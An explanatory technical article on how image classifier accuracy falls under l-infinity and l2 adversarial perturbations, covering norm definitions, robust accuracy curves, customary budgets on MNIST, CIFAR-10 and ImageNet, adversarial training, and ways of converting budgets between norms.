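# How classifier accuracy falls under l-infinity and l2 adversarial perturbations of growing size

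## Perturbation size, norms and accuracy curves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer without changing the right one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a set of photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. A network that had correctly labelled the originals then labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Whether such a change exists for a given picture depends on how large a change the attacker may make. The two most common measures of size are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Accuracy falls as the limit rises under either norm, but the same numerical limit, such as 0.5, allows very different changes under each.

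A classifier here is a function f that takes d numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, with one per pixel in a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and all sizes below are on that scale. An input x has the correct label y, and a change to the input, δ, is also a list of d numbers. The change is an adversarial perturbation if f(x + δ) ≠ y, every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, and y is still the correct label for the altered image. No formula can check the last condition, so researchers try to meet it by keeping δ small, which is why it matters how they measure size.

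### The two norms

For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), the definitions are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Suppose an "image" has only four values, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and consider three possible changes to it.

| Change δ | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 |
| (0, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | √0.04 = 0.2 |
| (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | √0.01 = 0.1 |

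Moving all four values by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1. Moving only one value by 0.2 gives the same l2 norm but twice the l-infinity norm, while moving only one value by 0.1 gives the same l-infinity norm but half the l2 norm. The l2 norm depends on how many values move, whereas the l-infinity norm depends only on the largest move. With thousands of values instead of four, moving all of them by 0.1 gives a far larger l2 norm than moving one.

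The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size an attacker may use, and it is meaningful only for a stated norm. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) describe a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make, as a choice of distance function and scale. In the four-value example, an l-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all four values by 0.1 at once, but not change any value by 0.2. An l2 budget of 0.2 allows either of those changes, but not a change of 0.15 to all four values, which has an l2 length of 0.3.

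### Robust accuracy and the accuracy curve

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also assume that the attacker knows the model completely. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers estimate it by running attacks, which are search procedures for adversarial perturbations. Measured robust accuracy may be too high, because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, but it is never too low for the inputs tested, because every successful perturbation an attack finds is real.

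Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the accuracy curve. There is a second way to read the same curve, and it is often the more useful one. Each test input has a minimal adversarial distance r(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on it. If r(x) is greater than ε, no perturbation within the budget works and the input survives. If r(x) is ε or less, at least one perturbation works and the input is lost. Robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε, and this is how Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve:

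ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with r(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs)

An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so its distance is zero, and ρ(0) is therefore the clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. The curve can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because an input whose distance is within one limit is also within any larger limit. If a measured curve rises anywhere, the attack missed perturbations that exist.

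Suppose ten test inputs have minimal l2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. Clean accuracy is 90% because one input is misclassified and has distance zero. At a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is 60% because six distances exceed the budget. The curve falls to 50% at a budget of 0.6 and stays there until 0.7, and the median distance, 0.65, lies in this interval. In general, the 50% point of the curve is the median minimal distance if misclassified inputs count as zero. Leaving out the misclassified input would raise the median to 0.7. This difference is small, but it grows with the error rate. A classifier with clean accuracy below 50% has a median distance of zero and no 50% point on its curve.

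These plots go by several names, and some rise while others fall. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots the share of inputs that are already misclassified or that a perturbation of a given size can cause to be misclassified, so its curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. The paper also defines a "margin curve", which counts every input whose predicted label such a perturbation can change, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A margin curve therefore starts at zero for any classifier. Scionis and colleagues call the falling version a robustness–perturbation curve.

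### Three datasets

Most of the evidence about these curves comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, nearly all of them close to pure black or pure white. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

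ImageNet is much larger and closer to ordinary photography. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made it a standard benchmark. The contest version has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories. The images vary in resolution, so the number of input values depends on how a researcher crops and rescales them. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* took crops of 224 by 224 pixels, still a common size, which gives 150,528 values.

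| Dataset | Input | Number of values, d | Customary l-infinity budget | Customary l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 3.0 |

RobustBench uses the same CIFAR-10 budgets and the same l-infinity budget for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues also used these three in 2026, along with an l2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet. RobustBench does not rank MNIST models, and no l2 budget for MNIST is as standard as these.

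### Where the norms and the budgets came from

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, used the l2 norm to measure them. For each image, they looked for the change with the smallest l2 norm that made the network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They reported the results as a root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST must be multiplied by √784 = 28 to give an l2 length. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or a length of about 1.6, reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, which is considerably larger, caused no errors in the same network. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and an accuracy curve describes the effect of the best direction an attacker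 could choose at each size.

The argument for the l-infinity norm began with how computers store images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier's answer should not change when every value moves by less than the file can record. The l-infinity norm expresses this kind of limit, which applies to each value separately and does not grow with the number of values in the image. This is a good argument for the norm, but it does not justify the budgets now in use, such as 8/255, which allows eight recordable steps in every value, or 0.3 on MNIST, which allows more than seventy.

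Those two larger budgets come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained and tested networks at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. There is some case for a large budget on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used 0.25 there, arguing that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. But as Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. Every classifier must then give the same answer to all inputs, so on ten equally common classes robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Robust accuracy at that budget doesn't measure the quality of the classifier, because the grey image contains no information about the correct class.

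The range between one recordable step and uniform grey is wide, and the literature gives little guidance on which budget to choose within it. Croce and colleagues describe the established budgets as small enough that the true label should stay the same, while Risse and colleagues found canonical values but no stated reasons for them. Both can be right, because 8/255 on CIFAR-10 may well leave the true label intact, but so would 2/255 or 4/255, which were also in use when Risse and colleagues wrote. The choice matters because many papers report accuracy at only one budget, including 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers that Risse and colleagues examined from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020.

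### Adversarial training

The shape of an accuracy curve depends heavily on how the model was trained. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the loss on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

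For each batch of training images, adversarial training attacks the current network within the chosen norm and budget, then updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 each and limited the total change to any pixel value to 8/255.

Adversarial training works to a degree. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a one-step attack of size 0.25 to cut an MNIST network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy against their strongest direct attack, a result they called "far from satisfactory". On ordinary images it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Later models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models at an l-infinity budget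 of 8/255 range from 27% to 64% in robust accuracy and from 82% to 94% in clean accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers the starting point of the accuracy curve but makes accuracy fall more slowly as perturbations grow.

Adversarial training uses an attack with a particular norm and perturbation budget, so the resulting model is tied to that norm and budget. The field has strongly favoured l-infinity. Of the 30 robust models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 22 were adversarially trained in l-infinity alone and four in l2 alone.

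### Which budgets are comparable?

It is not obvious that the customary l-infinity and l2 budgets, which benchmark tables list side by side, are roughly equivalent. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the l-infinity budget halves while the l2 budget grows sixfold. Within CIFAR-10, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 permits perturbations with an l2 norm of up to about 1.74, more than three times the customary l2 budget of 0.5. When Scionis and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model that had adversarial training in l-infinity, it kept 51.5% accuracy at the l-infinity budget and 58.6% at the l2 budget, a much smaller gap than the difference in l2 norm would suggest.

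Budgets in the two norms can be matched in several ways. One is by the length of the longest change each permits. Another is by robust accuracy, pairing budgets at which a given model is equally accurate, though these pairs may shift from one model to the next. A third is by how large each budget can get before the correct label changes, which depends more on people and images than on classifiers. Budgets that match by one of these standards may be far apart by another, and the CIFAR-10 pair is already far apart in both length and loss of accuracy.

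## What the same budget permits in each norm

For any single change, the l2 norm is at least as large as the l-infinity norm and at most √d times as large:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

If a perturbation δ changes an input of d values, its l2 norm lies between m and √d m, where m = ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One term in that sum is m² and the rest cannot be negative, so the root is at least m. None of the d terms exceeds m², so the root is at most √d m. The l2 norm equals m when only one value changes, and √d m when every value changes by the same amount, up or down. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the l2 norms of two perturbations with the same l-infinity norm can differ by a factor of about 55.

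### A cube and a ball

The changes within an l-infinity budget ε form a cube centred on the image, with sides of length 2ε and one axis for each of the d input values. The changes within an l2 budget form a ball. The cube's faces lie at a distance ε from the centre and its corners at ε√d, the largest l2 norm the l-infinity budget allows. In two dimensions, a corner is about 1.4 times as far away as a face. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which cuts off parts of both shapes, but at the customary budgets an attacker can still reach at least one corner of the cube because every value can move by 0.3 in at least one direction.

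| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Full length, ε√d | Customary l2 budget | l2 budget as share of full length | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 29% | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 49% | 2.0/255 |

Measured by l2 length, the l2 budgets look much smaller than the l-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change only 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255, with the rest unchanged. On ImageNet, an l2 budget of 3.0 lets an attacker change about a quarter of the values by 4/255.

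But the same l2 budgets permit changes that the l-infinity budgets forbid. The CIFAR-10 attacker can change a single value by the full 0.5, which is half the brightness range and about sixteen times 8/255. On ImageNet, a budget of 3.0 is enough to turn three pixels from pure black to pure white, since that changes nine colour values by 1 each and √9 = 3. Neither region contains the other, as is the case whenever the l2 budget lies between ε and ε√d.

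### Three conversions

An l2 guarantee also holds for l-infinity changes up to ε if its ball contains the whole l-infinity cube, which in d dimensions requires a radius of at least ε√d. Randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, typically yields l2 guarantees. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives the l2 radii needed on CIFAR-10 as 0.4347 to cover an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and 1.739 to cover 8/255. The best smoothing result it cites for 2/255 certified 62.6% of images. At 16/255, every smoothing method fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same conversion to extend its l2 proofs to l-infinity, enlarging the radius by a factor of up to √d.

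In the other direction, the largest ball inside the cube has radius ε, so a guarantee at 8/255 in l-infinity covers an l2 radius of only 0.031. Containment also means that, for any model, an l2 budget that lowers accuracy as much as an l-infinity budget ε must lie between ε and ε√d. On CIFAR-10 that range runs from 0.031 to 1.74, which is too wide to be of much help.

Matching by equal length pairs an l-infinity budget with the l2 budget whose longest permitted change has the same l2 length. For an l-infinity budget of ε on an input with d dimensions, the matching l2 budget is ε√d, the same formula as before, but now used to claim that the two budgets are comparable. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses this conversion for a budget of 3/255 on 224 by 224 colour images, which gives a worst-case l2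 norm of about 5 (more precisely, 4.6).

In a talk discussed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Goodfellow compared an l2 budget of 3.96 on MNIST with an l-infinity budget of 3.96/√784, or about 0.14, which allows the same maximum l2 length. The l2 ball contained both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so a permitted change could alter the true digit, while the l-infinity cube blocked the class changes he tried. He concluded that l-infinity was the better norm. The paper calls this comparison unfair to l2 because the cube lies entirely inside the ball and fills a share of its volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels, to about 10⁻²⁴⁵ for MNIST.

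The paper proposes matching volumes instead. The cube has volume (2ε)^d. The ball's volume, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it, is π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(1 + d/2), where r is the radius and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

r = (2ε/√π) · Γ(1 + d/2)^(1/d) ≈ √(2/(πe)) · ε√d ≈ 0.484 ε√d

where the approximation holds for large d. The matching l2 radius is about 4.1 for MNIST, 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and 2.95 for ImageNet. The customary ImageNet l2 budget of 3.0 is thus within 2% of the equal-volume radius, probably by accident, since the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is far below its own. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, chose their CIFAR-10 budgets by this rule and arrived at 0.03 and 0.8.

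Matching the two budgets by volume would roughly double the l-infinity budget in Goodfellow's example, to 0.3. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness* still considers l-infinity probably the better norm for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Its counterexample is a set of faint drawings in which a basketball and a soccer ball differ by at most 0.11 at any pixel. An l-infinity budget of 0.11 can turn one into the other, but the l2 budget of equal volume cannot.

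### Why equal size is not equal damage

Volume gives equal weight to every permitted change, but an attacker needs only one that works. Volume is also extremely sensitive to the radius. Cutting an l2 budget on CIFAR-10 by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.495, removes all but about four parts in 10¹⁴ of the ball's volume, yet accuracy should change little. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the ball's volume is nearly 700 orders of magnitude smaller than the cube's, but the l-infinity-trained model that Scionis and colleagues attacked was only about seven percentage points more accurate against attacks limited to the ball than against those limited to the cube.

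Successful attacks also have a greater l2 length than typical points in the cube. A point drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 cube at 8/255 has a length close to ε√(d/3), or about 1.0. When Araujo and colleagues ran l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.031, the perturbations had an average length of 1.40 on an undefended model and 1.64 on a model trained against l2 attacks. The maximum possible length at that budget is 1.72, so the attacks pushed most values to or near their limits.

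Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average adversarial perturbation had length 0.08, while random noise had to reach length 0.97 before more than 1% of draws changed the predicted label. The paper proves that for linear classifiers this gap grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension.

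Araujo and colleagues proved that when an l2 ball and an l-infinity cube have equal volume, the fraction they share tends to zero as the dimension d grows. In two dimensions, a circle and a square of equal area share about 91% of their area. In high dimensions, almost every point of the cube lies about 0.577 ε√d from the centre, outside the ball's radius of 0.484 ε√d. For d = 3,072, their bound puts the shared fraction below one part in 10¹². They inferred that a defence against l-infinity attacks is unlikely to work against l2 attacks.

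That would follow if adversarial examples were spread evenly through the two regions, but their measurements suggest otherwise. At equal-volume budgets, their undefended CIFAR-10 model fell to 0% accuracy under both attacks. A model with l-infinity adversarial training kept 43% under the l-infinity attack and 37% under the l2 attack, so much of the protection carried over despite the tiny overlap. A model with l2 adversarial training kept 37% under the l-infinity attack and 52% under the l2 attack. The l2 budget was therefore more damaging than the l-infinity budget for the l-infinity-trained model, but less damaging for the l2-trained one. No formula that uses only ε and d can reproduce that reversal, so a conversion meant to predict damage has to use a property of the model, such as its gradient.

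### Where attacks in one norm land in another

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, counted how often an adversarial example made in one norm also satisfies the limit in another on ordinarily trained networks. They included the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. Their budgets were smaller than usual.

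| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity budget | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| l2 budget | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| l1 budget | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| l2 examples within the l-infinity budget | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| l-infinity examples within the l2 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| l1 examples within the l2 budget | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| l2 examples within the l1 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
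| l1 examples within the l-infinity budget, or the reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ratio between the budgets explains part of the pattern. On MNIST the l2 budget is three times the l-infinity budget, so an l2 perturbation leaves the l-infinity cube only if one pixel accounts for more than a ninth of its squared length. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs the ratio is 12.75, so the perturbation leaves the cube if a single value accounts for more than about 1/163 of the squared length. But these two datasets have very different overlaps, 16% and 0.3%, despite having the same ratio, so the images and the networks matter too.

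A zero in this table means that the attack found no examples in the shared region, not that none exist. Nothing in an l1 attack keeps individual changes small unless a separate limit is added. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a cap on the change to each value and searches within both limits. On an undefended ImageNet network with an l1 budget of 20, a cap of 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. On a CIFAR-10 network with an l1 budget of 4, a cap of 8/255 reduced it from 96.9% to 93.0%. These caps equal the usual l-infinity budgets, so the capped perturbations satisfy both norms' limits. The budgets are looser than those of Croce and Hein on CIFAR-10, and results varied more on adversarially trained models, but the zeros don't prove that the norms expose separate weaknesses.

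Provable robustness inside the l-infinity cube does not guarantee robustness to l2 changes, even on MNIST, where every l2 example fell inside the cube. Croce and Hein checked three networks trained for provable l-infinity robustness and could certify fewer than 1% of test images at an l2 budget of 0.3. A proof has to cover the whole l2 ball, part of which lies outside the cube.

### What l1 and l-infinity robustness give together

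Two guarantees can secure more l2 robustness than either one does alone. The l1 norm is at most √d times the l2 norm, so an l1 guarantee at ε₁ secures an l2 radius of ε₁/√d. With the customary CIFAR-10 budgets, 12 in l1 and 8/255 in l-infinity, the l1 guarantee alone secures 0.217 and the l-infinity guarantee alone secures 0.031. Combining the regions directly adds almost nothing. The shortest change that escapes both has length

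√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

which is about 0.218. It moves one value to the edge of the l-infinity limit and spreads the rest thinly over all the others until the sum reaches the l1 limit.

The gain appears when the classifier is affine, meaning that its decision boundaries are flat. If both regions lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every point on a straight line between them. The guarantee then covers the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains both. Croce and Hein proved that the largest l2 ball inside this hull has radius

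r₂ = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and ε₁ lies between ε∞ and dε∞. The terms in α hardly matter, and without them the radius is √(ε₁ε∞), the geometric mean of the two budgets. It does not depend on d. For the CIFAR-10 budgets the formula gives 0.614, nearly three times the radius from the union alone. At the most favourable ratio of budgets, ε₁/ε∞ = √d, the hull's advantage is 3.8-fold for MNIST and 5.3-fold for CIFAR-10.

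Many neural networks are piecewise affine, so the hull formula applies exactly in a region around each image and is a rule of thumb beyond it. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested the formula by briefly retraining one CIFAR-10 network against l1 and l-infinity attacks at several pairs of budgets. Every pair had the same geometric mean, about 0.62, while the radius from the union alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting l2 accuracy curves were similar for all the pairs, which matches the hull formula's prediction but not the union formula's. For ImageNet, budgets of 255 in l1 and 4/255 in l-infinity give an l2 radius of almost exactly 2, below the customary 3.0.

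## Why a shorter l2 change can do equal damage

A linear classifier with two classes is the simplest model that allows an exact comparison of the two norms. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses the label by the sign of the total, called the score:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A change δ moves the score by w·δ. To cause an error on a correctly classified input, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which counts as an error here, so w·δ must equal −s(x). How small δ can be depends on the norm, because each norm limits w·δ differently.

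### The distance to a flat boundary

If no value changes by more than ‖δ‖∞, then the change in value i moves the score by at most |wᵢ| ‖δ‖∞. Adding these up over all the values gives

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖∞ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ‖δ‖∞ ‖w‖₁

For the l2 norm, only the part of δ that lies along the direction of w affects the score, and that part is no longer than δ itself. So

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ‖w‖₂

Both limits are cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) is the lp norm and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm, and the lq norm of w is the largest movement in the score that a change of lp size 1 can produce. The dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

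An attacker who needs |w·δ| = |s(x)| must therefore use a change of at least the following size:

r∞(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

r₂(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

These are the minimal adversarial distances, because in each norm there is a change that reaches the limit exactly:

δ∞ = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w)

δ₂ = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The best l-infinity perturbation changes every value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The best l2 perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight. Risse and colleagues give one formula for every norm with p above 1, in which the change to value i is proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)). The exponent is 1 for l2 and 0 for l-infinity.

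The four-value image x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4) from earlier, with weights w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and b = −3.7, has a score of 0.9. The weights have norms ‖w‖₁ = 9 and ‖w‖₂ = 5.

| | Best l-infinity perturbation | Best l2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Change δ | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.144, −0.072, −0.072, −0.036) |
| l-infinity norm | 0.1 | 0.144 |
| l2 norm | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Both changes bring the score to zero. The l2 perturbation is 10% shorter, but it moves the first value by more than an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows.

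### One factor for the whole curve

The two distance formulas have the same numerator, so dividing one by the other removes the input altogether:

r₂(x) = k · r∞(x), where k = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

This holds for every input that the classifier labels correctly. It also holds for the misclassified inputs, whose distance is zero in both norms. An input therefore survives an l-infinity budget of ε exactly when it survives an l2 budget of kε, and the shares of surviving inputs are equal:

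ρ₂(kε) = ρ∞(ε)

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the budget axis of the accuracy curve. The l2 and l-infinity budgets that give equal accuracy therefore satisfy ε₂ = k ε∞, with the same k at every level of accuracy. Risse and colleagues proved that this proportionality holds for any pair of lp norms.

The factor k lies between 1 and √d, by the same inequality that bounds the length of a perturbation. It reaches √d only when all the weights have the same magnitude, and it equals 1 when a single weight is nonzero. If m weights are equal and the rest are zero, k is √m, so k² is roughly the number of inputs that strongly affect the classifier's output. The table applies this to CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

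| Weights | k | l2 budget with equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of equal magnitude | 55.4 | 1.74 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 | 44.2 | 1.39 |
| 300 weights of 1, the rest 0.05 | 25.0 | 0.79 |
| 254 equal weights, the rest 0 | 15.9 | 0.50 |
| One nonzero weight | 1 | 0.031 |

Only the first row gives the same result as matching the two budgets by full length. The usual budgets, 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, would do equal damage to a linear classifier that relied on about 254 of its 3,072 inputs.

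### Where the extra length goes

The third row shows why the l2 change can be so much shorter. At 8/255, the best l-infinity perturbation moves the score by 13.8. The 300 inputs with large weights account for 9.4 of this, and the other 2,772 for only 4.3. Every input moves by the same amount, so those 2,772 make up 90% of the squared length. An attacker with an l-infinity limit has no reason to leave them unchanged, because changing one input does not reduce how far the others can move.

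Every change to an input value uses up part of the l2 budget, so the best l2 perturbation changes the 300 important values by 11.4/255 each and the others by less than 0.6/255. It changes the score by 13.8, the same as the l-infinity perturbation, but its l2 length is 0.79 instead of 1.74. This is possible only because the l2 budget allows individual values to change by more than 8/255.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, ran a test of this kind on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported 99% error for such a model when every pixel moved by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the weights. Galloway and colleagues started the weights at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and trained with a penalty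 on large weights. The same attack then caused 59.1% error, but error on unaltered images was about 4%, up from 1.6% for the earlier model.

They next replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to an l2 length of 1, then multiplied by 100 and cut off at 0.25 for each pixel. This attack caused 58.9% error, nearly the same as before, while the average l2 distortion fell by about one eighth, from 4.57% to 4.00%.

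The l2 perturbation is only slightly shorter, probably in large part because of how the attack is designed. Multiplying by 100 pushes a pixel to the full 0.25 whenever its entry in the scaled gradient exceeds 0.0025, and a typical entry for 784 pixels is about 0.036. The attack therefore still moves most pixels as far as the sign attack does, and moves a pixel less only if its weight is very close to zero. Many of these pixels lie near the edge of the image, where the sign attack adds a noisy border but digits rarely reach. Galloway and colleagues did not test the best l2 perturbation, which would have shown how much shorter an attacker can make the change. They also found the altered images ambiguous to people, so some of the 59% may reflect digits that were no longer clear 3s or 7s.

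### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input value. Near a given image, however, it behaves approximately like a linear function, and the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The gradient g is a list of d numbers, each of which is the rate at which the loss rises as one input value increases. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the best perturbation of size ε raises the loss by approximately

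ε∞ ‖g‖₁ for an l-infinity budget

ε₂ ‖g‖₂ for an l2 budget

The approximation becomes exact as the budget shrinks to zero. Setting the two rises equal gives ε₂ = ε∞ ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂. The factor ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ is the same as before, with the gradient g in place of the weights, but a network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so the factor does too.

The size of these norms depends on the number of inputs, d. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of an l-infinity attack on a linear model grows in proportion to d, because each extra input adds a term to the sum of absolute weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the weights typically get smaller as inputs are added. Before training, programmers usually draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer.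 A typical weight in a neuron with d inputs is then about 1/√d, so the l1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d and the l2 norm is about √(d × 1/d) = 1.

It has also been proved for deep networks, whatever the arrangement of layers, that the l1 norm of the gradient grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, while the l2 norm stays constant. A fixed l-infinity budget therefore does more damage to networks with larger inputs, but a fixed l2 budget does not. To match an l-infinity budget of ε∞, an l2 budget has to be a constant fraction of ε∞√d, the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every input coordinate by ε∞.

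The proof makes several assumptions about the network:

- Each neuron passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and this blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and the usual starting variance, and they are uncorrelated with one another.
- Every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of ordinary convolutional networks.

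Networks satisfy these conditions well at the start of training but not afterwards. The proof also does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output and are among the most common image classifiers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. They trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The average l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d after training, and the share of images vulnerable to attack grew with it, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

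Larger images need not cause this growth. A classifier could average each group of copied pixels and then apply the original network. The smallest l-infinity change that fools it would be the same as on the small images, and the smallest l2 change would be larger, because an attacker would have to change every copy. Ordinary training did not produce such a classifier, but adversarial training came close, with much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size.

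In another experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, including adversarial training in each norm and direct penalties on the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient. The average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. The average l1 and l2 norms were also nearly proportional across the networks, with the same slope for every training method. If this held in general, one conversion factor would work for all networks with the same input size.

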